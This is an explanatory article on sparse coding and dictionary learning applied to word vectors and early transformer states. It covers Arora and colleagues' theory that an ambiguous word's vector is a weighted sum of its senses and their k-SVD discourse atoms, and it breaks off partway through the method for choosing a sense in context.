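# Dictionary learning on word embeddings and early transformer activations, 2015 to 2022

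## Word vectors, hidden states and the sparse coding problem

Dictionary learning, also called sparse coding, describes a large collection of vectors (lists of numbers) as combinations of shared parts, with only a few parts in each combination. Language models represent words as vectors whose individual numbers mean little to a human reader. Between about 2015 and 2022, several groups of researchers used dictionary learning to look for meaningful parts, such as a direction shared by medical words or one shared by superlative adjectives. They worked first on the fixed vectors that programs such as word2vec and GloVe assign to words, and later on the internal states of BERT, an early transformer. Researchers now address the same problem in much larger language models by training small neural networks, called sparse autoencoders, on the models' internal states.

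### Fixed vectors and contextual vectors

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of a few hundred numbers that represents a word type. The word "tie" has one vector, whether it refers to a necktie or a drawn match. A program learns the numbers from which words occur near each other in text, without definitions or human labels.

Word2vec, developed at Google, learns word vectors by prediction. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes two versions. The skip-gram version uses each word in a text to predict the words a few places before and after it, while the other version predicts the middle word from its neighbours. In skip-gram each word has two vectors, one for its role as the centre word and one for its role as a neighbour. The model assigns a higher probability to a pair of words when the centre vector of one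 and the neighbour vector of the other have a higher dot product (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates). Comparing each pair against the whole vocabulary would take too much computation, so Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, trained the model only to distinguish a real neighbour from a few randomly drawn words, 5 to 20 for small datasets and as few as 2 to 5 for large ones. Each training step moves a word's vector towards the vectors of its real neighbours and away from those of the random words. Words that appear near the same neighbours therefore end up with similar vectors.

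GloVe, from Stanford, starts by passing once through the text and counting how often each word appears near each other word. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, argue that the useful information lies in ratios. In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was about 12 times as likely to appear near "steam" as near "ice". The ratio was close to 1 for "water" and "fashion", which do not distinguish the two. GloVe fits its vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of their count. This turns a ratio of counts into a difference between vectors. Fixed word vectors are still in use. Stanford's language-processing group released a new set in July 2025, trained on up to 220 billion tokens (words and pieces of words).

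A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, starts with a fixed vector for each word and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the other words in the sentence to compute a new vector for the word, called a hidden state. Hidden states are contextual vectors, so "tie" gets a different one in every sentence. Google's BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented in *BERT* (2018), uses the words to the left and right in every layer.

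A word's hidden states vary widely with context. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) took words that occur in at least five different contexts and measured how much of the variation among each word's contextual vectors a single direction could explain in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo. Contextual vectors all point roughly the same way, which inflates this share for any set of words, so Ethayarajh subtracted the share for randomly chosen words. The adjusted share averaged under 5 per cent in every layer of all three models, which means a single direction explained hardly more about one word's vectors than about those of a random set of words. Words such as "the" and "of" varied more than almost any others, although they do not have many senses, so the models were not simply assigning each word one of a short list of senses.

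Dictionary learning on fixed word vectors uses one vector per word, 400,000 in GloVe's smallest download. With contextual vectors, it uses one for every occurrence of every word in a text, at every layer a researcher wants to study.

### Readable neighbours, unreadable coordinates

Vectors of related words lie close together. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. UMass' *Word Embedding Demo* (2020), a notebook from a university course, ranks the whole vocabulary of a 50-dimensional GloVe set by similarity to "football". The top results after "football" itself are "soccer" (0.90), "league" (0.89), "basketball" (0.88) and "club" (0.86). Differences between vectors also carry meaning. Mikolov and colleagues reported that the vector for "Madrid" minus the vector for "Spain" plus the vector for "France" lies closer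 to "Paris" than to any other word.

The individual numbers in a word vector are hard to interpret. The same notebook prints the vector for "the", which begins 0.418, 0.250, −0.412 and has one very large value, 4.007, in 31st place. Nothing shows what the 31st coordinate stands for, and sorting the vocabulary by a single coordinate seldom helps. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, did this for the five coordinates that varied most in another 50-dimensional set, and the top words on one of them included "sergeant", "comments", "critics", "she" and "videos". Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, state that single dimensions of most word embeddings have no semantic meaning. In short, this is because training constrains only the dot products between vectors, and rotating all the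 axes together does not change them.

Lists of neighbours give only one number per pair of words, so they don't show why two words are close. "Football" is near "soccer", "coaching" and "nfl" for three different reasons, which cosine similarity does not distinguish. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about "man" and "woman", which both describe human beings but are usually considered opposites. A more useful description would break a word's vector into components, such as how much comes from sport and how much from business. Sparse coding is a method for finding these components when they aren't known in advance.

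### The sparse coding problem

Let x stand for any vector in the collection, with n numbers in it. Sparse coding looks for a dictionary D, a set of m directions that also have n numbers each. Each direction is an atom. For every x, the method also looks for a sparse code a, a list of m coefficients that say how much of each atom x contains, nearly all of them zero. The product Da is the sum of the atoms, each multiplied by its coefficient, and it should come close to x. The problem is to choose D and all the codes so as to minimise

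Σ ( ‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁ )

where the sum runs over the whole collection. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared length of what is missing after the atoms have rebuilt x. The second term, the ℓ1 penalty, adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, and the number λ sets its weight. With λ at zero, nothing discourages a code from using every atom. With λ very large, the cheapest code is all zeros and rebuilds nothing.

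The formula needs a limit on the size of the atoms. Otherwise, doubling every atom and halving every coefficient would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, and one could repeat this forever. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) requires every atom to have length 1. Zhang and colleagues allow a length of at most 1, and Faruqui and colleagues add a small penalty on the size of D.

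A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms (m) than the vectors have dimensions (n). Zhang and colleagues, for example, learned 1,000 atoms for 300-dimensional vectors. An overcomplete dictionary can represent more topics than there are dimensions, but it also gives every vector infinitely many exact decompositions, so a sparsity penalty is needed to select among them. Arora and colleagues keep m much smaller than the vocabulary so that words have to share atoms, because giving each word its own atom would make the decomposition uninformative.

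Some researchers also require the coefficients in the codes to be non-negative. A word can then contain a lot of an atom, a little or none, so each atom is read in only one direction and an opposite meaning needs its own atom. Patrik Hoyer's original version of this method, from 2002, also required the atoms to be non-negative, whereas Faruqui and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues restrict only the codes.

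Arora and colleagues drop the sparsity penalty and instead minimise Σ ‖x − Da‖² with at most k non-zero coefficients in each code. With k = 1 this is close to ordinary clustering, in which each word belongs to a single group, and a larger k lets a word belong to several groups to different degrees. A fixed k is easy to understand, but it sets the same limit for every word, and Zhang and colleagues object that some words involve more factors than others. The best set of atoms is also hard to find exactly. There are about 265 trillion ways to choose 5 atoms out of 2,000, so practical methods settle for a good choice.

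### An example in two dimensions

The vector x = (1.2, 1.6) has length 2. A dictionary with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) is overcomplete because it has three atoms in two dimensions. The first two atoms reconstruct x exactly with coefficients 1.2 and 1.6. The third does so alone with a coefficient of 2, and various mixtures of all three also work.

| Coefficients on the three atoms | Reconstruction error | Sum of absolute values (ℓ1) | Sum of squares |
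|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.6, 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The error is zero in every row, so the choice depends only on the penalty. The ℓ1 penalty is 2.8 for the two axis atoms and 2.0 for the third atom alone, so it favors the third atom. A sum-of-squares penalty, which is common elsewhere in machine learning, would have favored the mixture of all three atoms. A limit of k non-zero coefficients selects the third atom when k = 1, but when k = 2 the first and last rows tie, because both rebuild x perfectly with at most two atoms.

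The ℓ1 penalty also shrinks the coefficient it leaves nonzero. With λ = 0.2 and c as the coefficient on the third atom, the reconstruction error is (2 − c)² and the penalty is 0.2c. At c = 2 the total is 0.40. At c = 1.9 the error rises to 0.01 but the penalty falls to 0.38, giving the minimum total of 0.39. The rebuilt vector is (1.14, 1.52), which has the right direction but is 5 per cent too short.

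For a single atom of length 1, the penalty subtracts λ/2 from the coefficient, and any coefficient that would have been smaller than λ/2 becomes exactly zero. The method is meant to produce these zeros, and the shrinkage is a side effect. Smaller coefficients lose a larger share of their value. At λ = 0.2, a coefficient of 2 loses a twentieth and a coefficient of 0.4 loses a quarter. Values of λ are not directly comparable between papers. Zhang and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the reconstruction error, which doubles the shrinkage and would reduce the coefficient of 2 to 1.8 instead of 1.9. They settled on λ = 0.5 for word vectors with an average length of about 7.2. The variant that allows at most k nonzero coefficients has no penalty and so causes no shrinkage.

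### Alternating between codes and dictionary

The example took the dictionary as given, but in practice both D and the codes are unknown, and the joint problem is not convex. With a convex function, the value midway between two points is never higher than the average of the values at those points, so a search that always moves downhill cannot get stuck in the wrong place. Sparse coding lacks this guarantee because it multiplies one unknown by another. In the smallest case, x = 1 with a single atom d and a single coefficient a, setting both to 1 or both to −1 rebuilds x perfectly. With λ = 0.2, the objective is 0.2 at each solution. Midway between them, both numbers are zero, which rebuilds nothing, and the objective is 1. Non-negative codes rule out this sign flip, but reordering the atoms of a larger dictionary also gives two equally good solutions with worse ones in between.

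If either the codes or the dictionary is fixed, solving for the other is a convex problem. The standard procedure therefore finds the best codes for the current dictionary, then the best dictionary for those codes, and repeats. For example, if the dictionary for x = (1.2, 1.6) contains a single badly placed atom, (0.8, 0.6), and λ is again 0.2, the best coefficient is 1.82 and the objective is 0.69. With that coefficient fixed, the best atom of length 1 or less is (0.6, 0.8), which lowers the objective to 0.40. Solving for the coefficient again gives 1.9 and an objective of 0.39, and further rounds change nothing.

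In a real vocabulary, many words use each atom, so the second step is a compromise among them. Neither step, done exactly, can raise the loss, so the loss converges. It may not converge to the best solution, and a different starting dictionary may lead to different atoms. Zhang and colleagues process 100 word vectors at a time, taking up to 500 small steps to find the codes and then one step to improve the dictionary. They train for 200,000 steps, which takes two to three hours on a single graphics card. Most of the computation goes into searching for each code from scratch. Later methods avoid this search by using an encoder that computes the code in one pass.

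### Origins in the study of vision

The method came to language from neuroscience. In a 1996 *Nature* paper, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a dictionary to represent small patches of natural photographs with a sparse code. The atoms came to resemble short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the patterns to which simple cells in the visual cortex respond. In their 1997 paper, *Sparse Coding with an Overcomplete Basis Set*, they asked whether the cortex itself uses such a code. Arora and colleagues and Faruqui and colleagues both credit the 1997 paper, and Olshausen is a co-author of the study by Zhang and colleagues. Photographs contain visible edges, and it is plausible that a patch is a sum of a few of them. Word vectors may not have this kind of structure, because nothing in the training objective of word2vec or GloVe rewards a vector for being a sum of a few parts.

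## Why the vector of an ambiguous word is a weighted sum of its senses

Suppose someone labelled every "tie" in a corpus as a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act, and trained a separate vector for each sense. Arora and colleagues argue that the ordinary vector for "tie" would lie close to a weighted sum of these sense vectors, with no negative weights. They call this general claim about words with several senses the Linearity Assertion. Such a sum is a linear superposition of the senses. Labelling billions of words by hand is impractical, so they derived the claim from a simplified model of text and tested it indirectly.

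### A random walk over topics

The model comes from the group's earlier work. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, treat a corpus as the output of a process that drifts from topic to topic. At each point in the text there is a discourse vector c, which has as many coordinates as the word vectors and represents what the text is about at that point. Each word w has a fixed vector v_w, and its probability of appearing is

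Pr[w | c] = exp(c·v_w) / Z_c

where Z_c, the partition function, is the sum of exp(c·v_w) over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to 1. A word whose dot product with c is 3 is about 20 times as likely as a word whose dot product is 0. Between one word and the next, c takes a small random step, so neighbouring words come from nearly the same topic.

This process accounts for a quantity that word-embedding methods fit. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two words is the logarithm of how many times more often they appear together than chance would produce. Arora and colleagues averaged the probability of a word pair over all positions of c. Writing d for the number of dimensions, and taking Z_c to be roughly a constant Z, they obtained

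log p(w, w′) ≈ ‖v_w + v_w′‖² / 2d − 2 log Z

log p(w) ≈ ‖v_w‖² / 2d − log Z

Subtracting the logarithms of the two single-word probabilities from the logarithm of the pair's probability cancels Z and leaves PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w·v_w′ / d. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg had already shown that skip-gram vectors with enough dimensions would fit PMI shifted by a constant. The random walk gives a reason for the same relationship to hold in a few hundred dimensions.

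To study word senses, Arora and colleagues changed the model slightly. They drew c from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, a matrix that describes how much c varies in each direction, and used the same c for a whole window of n words. Since c no longer had a fixed length, they also assumed that Z_c is close to a constant times exp(‖c‖²).

### From contexts to a word's vector

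Theorem 1 states that the vector v_w of a word w is approximately a matrix A times the average vector of all the windows that contain w, where a window's vector is the average of the vectors of its words. The matrix A is the same for every word.

The proof estimates the topic c in two ways, from the word w alone and from the whole window of n words. For the single word, Bayes' rule gives p(c | w) ∝ p(w | c) p(c). Under the assumption about Z_c, the right-hand side is the exponential of a linear term plus a quadratic term in c, so p(c | w) is Gaussian with mean (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹ v_w, where I is the identity matrix. For the window, each word contributes a factor of the same kind, and the mean becomes (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ (v_w1 + … + v_wn).

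The expected topic given w alone must equal the average, over all windows containing w, of the expected topic given the full window. This is the law of total expectation, and it gives

(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹ v_w ≈ (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ E[v_w1 + … + v_wn | w is in the window]

Multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹ + 2I isolates v_w. Replacing the sum of the n vectors with n times their average then gives A = n(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹.

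The effect of A is easiest to see in coordinates where Σ is diagonal. If c has variance λ along one coordinate, A multiplies that coordinate by (n + 2nλ)/(1 + 2nλ). For a window of 20 words, the factor is about 14.6 when λ is 0.01 and about 1.5 when λ is 1, so A stretches the low-variance direction about ten times as much. The high-variance directions correspond to common topics and so to common words. Since almost every window contains words like "the" and "with", a plain average of context vectors leans towards them, and A reduces their share. When Arora and colleagues fitted A to real vectors, the words nearest the direction that it shrank most included "with", "as" and "the".

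They illustrate the effect with 1,000 Wikipedia windows containing "access", grouped into five clusters by topic. The four words nearest the centre of one cluster were "and", "a", "to" and "the". Once the centre was multiplied by A, the nearest four were "access", "accessible", "allowing" and "provide". Earlier researchers had clustered a word's contexts and used the cluster centres as sense vectors. This example suggests why some of those centres had uninformative neighbours.

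Arora and colleagues also tested Theorem 1 directly. They sampled paragraphs from Wikipedia and took a window of 20 words around each occurrence of each word. They averaged the vectors in each window, giving frequent words less weight, and then averaged over all of a word's occurrences. They fitted A on two thirds of the vocabulary and used it to predict the GloVe vectors of the other third. The average cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors was 0.94 with 250,000 paragraphs and 0.96 with a million. Without A it was about 0.58. The gap matters because the original random-walk model leads to the same theorem with A equal to the identity, in which case the averages alone would be sufficient. The high scores on words left out of the fit are good evidence that one linear map works for the whole vocabulary, but not that the map has the exact form in the proof, since the researchers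 fitted A freely.

### From one sense to several

Once a single map works for every context, the weighted sum follows in a few lines. Suppose a word w has two senses, which occur f₁ and f₂ times. Let α = f₁/(f₁ + f₂) and β = f₂/(f₁ + f₂) be their shares. If C₁ is the average context vector for the first sense and C₂ for the second, the average over all of w's contexts is αC₁ + βC₂. Applying Theorem 1, and using the fact that A is linear,

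v_w ≈ A(αC₁ + βC₂) = αAC₁ + βAC₂ ≈ αv_s1 + βv_s2

This result, Theorem 2, assumes that the vectors of all other words stay fixed while the sense vectors are trained. The approximation improves as the corpus grows and the averages stabilize.

For example, suppose a word occurs 900 times in one sense and 100 times in another, and the two sense vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. The word's vector is 0.9v_s1 + 0.1v_s2, with length √(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.906. Its cosine similarity is 0.994 with the common sense and 0.11 with the rare one.

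A cosine of 0.11 is hard to distinguish from noise. In 300 dimensions, the cosines between randomly oriented vectors have a standard deviation of about 0.06, so in a vocabulary of 68,000 such vectors, nearly 2,000 would have a cosine of at least 0.11 with any given vector. Words related to the rare sense would be hard to pick out from these in a list of nearest neighbours. Even when a sense is common, Theorem 2 doesn't identify the sense vectors in the sum, which is why Arora and colleagues turn to sparse coding.

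### The logarithm in an early version

A passage late in the published paper mentions a logarithm that is not in Theorem 2 and is probably left over from an earlier derivation. Arora and colleagues first posted the paper in January 2016 and revised it until December 2018. In an early version, they derived a weighted sum differently, and rare senses kept much more weight.

The early argument starts with two unrelated words and merges them into one, so that the two words play the part of two senses. It assumes that training fits dot products to PMI and that hardly any other word appears near both of the originals. In the example with 900 and 100 occurrences, a neighbour of the rare word appears beside the merged word exactly as often as it did beside the rare one. But the merged word is ten times as frequent, so the PMI falls by the logarithm of 10, about 2.3. A neighbour of the common word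 loses only log(10/9), or about 0.1. The best vector for the merged word is then approximately

(1 − κ₁c₁) v₁ + (1 − κ₂c₂) v₂

where κ₁ and κ₂ are the two losses and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. If the close neighbours of each word had a PMI of about 5 with it, the rare word would lose 2.3 out of 5 and keep a weight of roughly 0.54, while the common word would keep 0.98. The cosine with the rare sense would then be 0.48 instead of 0.11. Even for a sense a hundred times rarer than the main one, the loss in PMI is below 5, because a logarithm grows so slowly. Arora and colleagues concluded in that version that the logarithm seemed key to the success of their method.

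The two derivations therefore give different weights. Both start from sensible approximations, but these apply in different cases. If a word χ has PMIs of P₁ and P₂ with the two senses, its exact PMI with the ambiguous word is log(αe^P₁ + βe^P₂). When P₁ and P₂ are close to zero, this is nearly αP₁ + βP₂, the frequency-weighted average in Theorem 2. *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (Naito, Yokoi and colleagues, 2021) derives the same average in this way, without a random walk. But if the rare sense accounts for a tenth of the ambiguous word's uses, and χ has a PMI of 5 with that sense and 0 with the common one, the exact value is 2.76, while the weighted average is only 0.5. The logarithm therefore matters for words that strongly indicate a rare sense, which are the ones a researcher would want to find. Naito and colleagues acknowledge that PMIs in real text are not all small, although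 they report that the averaging formula held well in their experiment.

Rare senses are still difficult to recover in practice. Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019), in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, used manual annotations in Wikipedia to label words with the semantic classes of their senses, and trained classifiers to detect those classes from a word's single vector. The vectors generally represented frequent senses well and rare senses poorly. A classifier could also detect from the vector alone whether a word had one sense or several. These results are compatible with either set of weights, but if the logarithm does give rare senses extra weight, it is not enough for the vector to represent them well.

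### Merged words and dictionary senses

Arora and colleagues tested the weighted sum with pseudowords, which are artificial ambiguous words. They trained vectors on Wikipedia, picked random pairs of words, and replaced every occurrence of either word in a pair with a new token. Then they trained vectors for the new tokens while keeping the vectors of the unaffected words fixed. They used the original vectors of the two words as the true sense vectors and compared each pseudoword's trained vector with the sum that Theorem 2 predicts. They ran this test on GloVe and on SN, their own vectors trained on the random-walk model's formula for word pairs.

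| Vectors | Measure | 10 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Cosine similarity | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| GloVe | Relative error | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| SN | Cosine similarity | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| SN | Relative error | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Some of the decline comes from merging so much of the vocabulary. Arora and colleagues used 68,430 words in the early version, so merging 30,000 pairs would affect almost nine tenths of them. Most neighbours of a pseudoword would then be pseudowords too, and the original vectors would no longer describe its surroundings. This does not explain why SN fell to 0.72 with only 1,000 pairs.

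The test supports a weighted sum but does little to determine the weights. In the example with 900 and 100 occurrences, the two derivations give the rare sense weights of 0.1 and 0.54, yet the vectors they predict have a cosine similarity of 0.92. A match of 0.91 is therefore too loose to favour either derivation. The random pairs in the test also have unrelated meanings, whereas the senses of a real word are often related, as when "bank" means either a company or the building it owns.

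The other test used real senses from WordNet, a database of English word senses with definitions and example sentences. Arora and colleagues turned the text for each sense into a vector by averaging its word vectors and applying the map A. If the Linearity Assertion holds, a word's vector should lie close to the span of its sense vectors, which is the set of all their weighted sums. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on how the word vectors were trained. This is far above chance, since a randomly oriented vector in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.13 with the span of five others. But at a cosine of 0.72, nearly half of the vector's squared length lies outside the span. Short dictionary entries give only a rough estimate of a sense vector, which could account for much of the gap. The span also allows any weights, including negative ones, so this test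 is even less informative about the weights than the pseudoword test.

### How well the assumptions hold

The proofs assume, among other things, that Z_c barely depends on the direction of c, which lets them treat it as a known quantity. In the 2015 paper, Arora and colleagues computed Z_c for 1,000 random directions and found that most values were within 10 per cent of the mean. They saw similar concentration in other kinds of vectors, especially GloVe and the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours. All the discourse vectors in this test had the same length, so it does not check the later assumption that Z_c grows like exp(‖c‖²), which is the source of the 2I and 2nI in the formula for A.

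Z_c is nearly constant if the word vectors spread evenly in all directions, a property called isotropy. Arora and colleagues measured it by dividing the vectors' typical spread across directions by their spread in the narrowest one, so perfectly even vectors would score 1. Their own vectors scored about 3, GloVe 1.4, skip-gram 3.1 and the other version of word2vec 10.1. They regard all of these as small constants, which is enough for their proofs about analogies, but a tenfold difference between directions is far from an even spread. A third check tested the formula for log p(w), which implies that a vector's squared length rises linearly with the logarithm of the word's frequency. The correlation was 0.75, and it was stronger for frequent words.

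Naito and colleagues object that the random-walk theory and its rivals rely on assumptions that do not hold for real skip-gram and GloVe vectors. In skip-gram, the number of random words used in training shifts every dot product away from PMI, and in GloVe the constants added for each word have the same effect. Naito and colleagues found these shifts too large to ignore, and removed most of the error by subtracting the frequency-weighted average word vector from every vector. This also made sums of word vectors better at representing combined meanings, with a 3.5-fold improvement on one measure of accuracy. The correction matters less for Theorem 2, since its weights add up to 1 and moving the origin therefore changes both sides of the equation equally. This does not hold for the early version, because its weights do not add up to 1.

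The assumption of one topic per window is a simplification. The words in a window are independent of each other once c is known, so the model has no grammar or word order, and a window that crosses from one subject to another has no single c. A single c can still represent a mixture, and Arora and colleagues estimate that the discourse at a typical place in a text combines three or four atoms. Function words such as "the" fit badly because they appear whatever the topic is. Arora and colleagues therefore let each word also appear at random, with a probability proportional to its overall frequency. The best estimate of c is then the weighted average that they used in their tests, in which frequent words count for less.

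### Later theory of linear structure

Analogies, such as "Madrid is to Spain as Paris is to France", are the other well-known case of linear structure in word vectors, and researchers have studied them in more detail than word senses. They are hard to explain because PMI and dot products agree only roughly. Arora and colleagues found an average error of 17 per cent when they fitted one to the other, and solving an analogy involves six dot products, which is enough error to hide the right answer. Arora and colleagues attribute the success of analogies to the small number of dimensions. The difference between two vectors must satisfy one equation for each word in the vocabulary, but it has only a few hundred coordinates, so most of the noise averages out. With n words and d dimensions, the relative error shrinks by a factor of √(n/d), which is about 15 for 68,430 words and 300 dimensions.

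Later researchers obtained linear structure with fewer assumptions about how text arises. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) shows that a simple objective, which contrasts words that occur together with words that do not, is enough to produce it. The vectors did about as well on analogies as popular embeddings and trained in a fiftieth of the time. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) start from the matrix of ratios whose logarithm is PMI. Its top eigenvectors, the directions that capture its largest patterns, already contain the analogies. Adding more eigenvectors strengthens the analogies up to a point, and taking the logarithm of the matrix strengthens them further. The structure survives even when all the word pairs that form an analogy are removed from the corpus. Korchinski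 and colleagues derive all of these properties from a mathematical model. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to the task on which current language models train, and traces semantic concepts to the principal components of the training data's statistics.

This later work supports the general idea that regularities in co-occurrence counts become directions in the vector space, and it suggests that the random walk is one of several sufficient explanations. It does not establish how much weight a rare sense receives. The directions it describes also differ from those that sparse coding looks for. They are principal components, which are at right angles to each other, so a 300-dimensional space has room for at most 300 of them. Arora and colleagues looked for about 2,000 atoms to cover the senses of a whole vocabulary.

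## Finding discourse atoms and separating word senses with them

If Theorem 2 holds, the vector for "tie" is a weighted sum of sense vectors, but infinitely many sets of sense vectors give the same sum. Even someone who knew that the weights were 0.9 and 0.1 could choose any vector for the common sense and then solve for a rare-sense vector that makes the sum exact. It is therefore impossible to recover a word's senses from its vector alone.

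Arora and colleagues get the missing information from the rest of the vocabulary. The clothing sense of "tie" occurs in the same kinds of context as "trousers" and "waistcoat", so the vectors of all three words should share a component. They follow the linguist J. R. Firth, who held that the words around a word determine its sense. On this view, each sense of "tie" belongs to a topic in which "tie" is a likely word. The random-walk model lets them look for these topics without already knowing the senses. In the model, a word is likely under a discourse vector c when its own vector has a high dot product with c, so the important topics should be directions along which many word vectors have a large component. One can search for such directions using the word vectors alone. Arora and colleagues call the directions they found discourse atoms.

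Sharing atoms also makes it much harder to fit arbitrary vectors. A vocabulary of 60,000 words with 300-dimensional vectors contains 18 million numbers. Giving each word five sense vectors of its own would take 90 million numbers, more than enough to fit every word vector perfectly. With 2,000 shared atoms and five coefficients per word, there are only about 900,000 numbers to adjust, apart from the choice of atoms for each word. A good fit is therefore evidence that the words have components in common.

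### The k-SVD algorithm

Arora and colleagues used 300-dimensional vectors trained on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They decomposed the vectors with k-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein developed for signals in general in *K-SVD* (2006). Like other sparse coding methods, it alternates between updating the codes and updating the dictionary. *Integrating topic modeling and word embedding to characterize violent deaths* (Arseniev-Koehler, Cochran and colleagues, 2021) explains how k-SVD works on word vectors.

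The algorithm starts with a random dictionary. It usually finds the codes by a procedure called orthogonal matching pursuit, which treats each word vector separately:

1. Pick the atom closest to the word vector by cosine similarity, and project the vector onto it to get a coefficient.
2. Subtract the result from the word vector. What remains is the residual.
3. Pick the atom closest to the residual.
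4. Recompute the coefficients of all the atoms picked so far, so that together they fit the full word vector as well as possible.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the word has five atoms.

The procedure is fast but greedy, so it never drops an atom it has chosen. For example, x = (1, 1, 0) is exactly the sum of the atoms (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If the dictionary also contains (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), the algorithm picks that atom first, because its dot product with x is 1.2, against 1 for each of the others. With a limit of two atoms, it can then add only one of the others. The recomputed coefficients are 0.94 and 0.44, and about 22 per cent of the squared length of x is still missing. In the same way, a word with two equally strong senses could end up with an atom that lies between them.

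The dictionary step updates one atom at a time. The algorithm takes the words whose codes use that atom and subtracts the contribution of each word's other atoms from its vector. It then finds the direction, with one coefficient per word, that best reconstructs the remainders. The singular value decomposition (the "SVD" in the name) gives the exact solution. This direction replaces the old atom, and the new coefficients replace the old ones. The update leaves out words that did not already use the atom, so no word can exceed its limit of five atoms.

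The dictionary step can never increase the error, but the greedy search for codes can, so the error isn't guaranteed to fall steadily. In practice people stop after a set number of rounds. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues allowed at most ten.

### Five atoms per word and 2,000 in total

Arora and colleagues chose both numbers by experiment. They also tried varying the limit by word, for example according to its frequency, but a fixed limit of five worked just as well.

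They explain why allowing more atoms per word does not help. The atoms in a word's code tend to point in quite different directions, so their squared coefficients add up to at most roughly the squared length of the word vector. If the vector has length 1, five equal coefficients can be no larger than about 0.45, and twenty can be no larger than about 0.22. In 300 dimensions, the best match among 2,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.2 with any given vector. Many of the extra atoms would therefore be chance matches, and a rare sense with a weight of only 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from them. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues found that allowing more atoms per word reconstructed the vectors in their data better but made the topics less coherent.

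The algorithm allows negative coefficients, but nearly all came out positive. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the topics a word appears in explain its occurrences better than the topics it doesn't appear in.

To choose the number of atoms, they ran the algorithm several times from different random starts. A large fraction of the atoms from one run had a very close match in another. Combining the two sets and merging the duplicates left about 2,000 atoms, roughly the size of a single set. If the atoms had depended mainly on the random start, the combined set would have been nearly twice as large. This is good evidence that the atoms reflect something stable in the vectors, though it doesn't show that they are meaningful.

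About 100 of the atoms had no clear meaning. Some appeared in the codes of many words, and others had no words close to them. Arora and colleagues excluded both kinds. They think such atoms arise because a model based only on topics cannot account for some regularities in text, such as those due to grammar and very common words.

The remaining atoms are fairly specific. One is closest to "instagram", "twitter", "facebook" and "tumblr", and another to "membrane", "mitochondria" and "cytosol". A third covers horse racing, with "thoroughbred", "preakness" and "filly". In an early version of the paper, Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding again, to the atoms themselves, approximating each one with at most two of 200 broader directions. The atom for biochemistry was approximately a combination of a direction for biology and one for chemistry.

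### The atoms of "tie" and "spring"

Arora and colleagues list the five atoms for each of two ambiguous words, with the six words nearest to each atom. The algorithm produces only the atoms, so the topic labels in the table are a reader's summary.

| Word | Nearest words to the atom | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| tie | trousers, blouse, waistcoat, skirt, sleeved, pants | clothing |
| tie | season, teams, winning, league, finished, championship | sports leagues |
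| tie | scoreline, goalless, equaliser, clinching, scoreless, replay | match results |
| tie | wires, cables, wiring, electrical, wire, cable | electrical wiring |
| tie | operatic, soprano, mezzo, contralto, baritone, coloratura | opera singers |
| spring | beginning, until, months, earlier, year, last | time of year |
| spring | dampers, brakes, suspension, absorbers, wheels, damper | vehicle suspension |
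| spring | flower, flowers, flowering, fragrant, lilies, flowered | flowers |
| spring | creek, brook, river, fork, piney, elk | streams |
| spring | humid, winters, summers, ppen, warm, temperatures | climate |

The method recovers several distinct senses from a single vector. For "tie", it separates neckties from drawn matches, and for "spring", it separates the season from the metal coil and the source of a stream. Arora and colleagues warn that the last one or two atoms in a list are often mistakes, and they cite these lists as examples. The opera atom for "tie" is clearly wrong, but the climate atom for "spring" is harder to judge, since "winters" and "summers" at least concern the seasons.

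Some of the other atoms do not correspond to separate senses either. Two of the atoms for "tie" concern sport, and three of those for "spring" have some connection with the season. No atom covers "spring" in the sense of leaping, and the only atom that might cover the physical act of tying is the one for wires and cables. This is expected if an atom represents a topic in which a word occurs. A sense that occurs in several topics can get several atoms, and a verb used in many different contexts may not get any.

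### Choosing a sense in context

The code lists a word's possible topics, but a reader usually wants to know which sense a particular sentence uses. For a word w in a context c, Arora and colleagues compute the probability that the atom a is the one in use:

p(a | c, w) ∝ p(a | w) p(a | c) / p(a)

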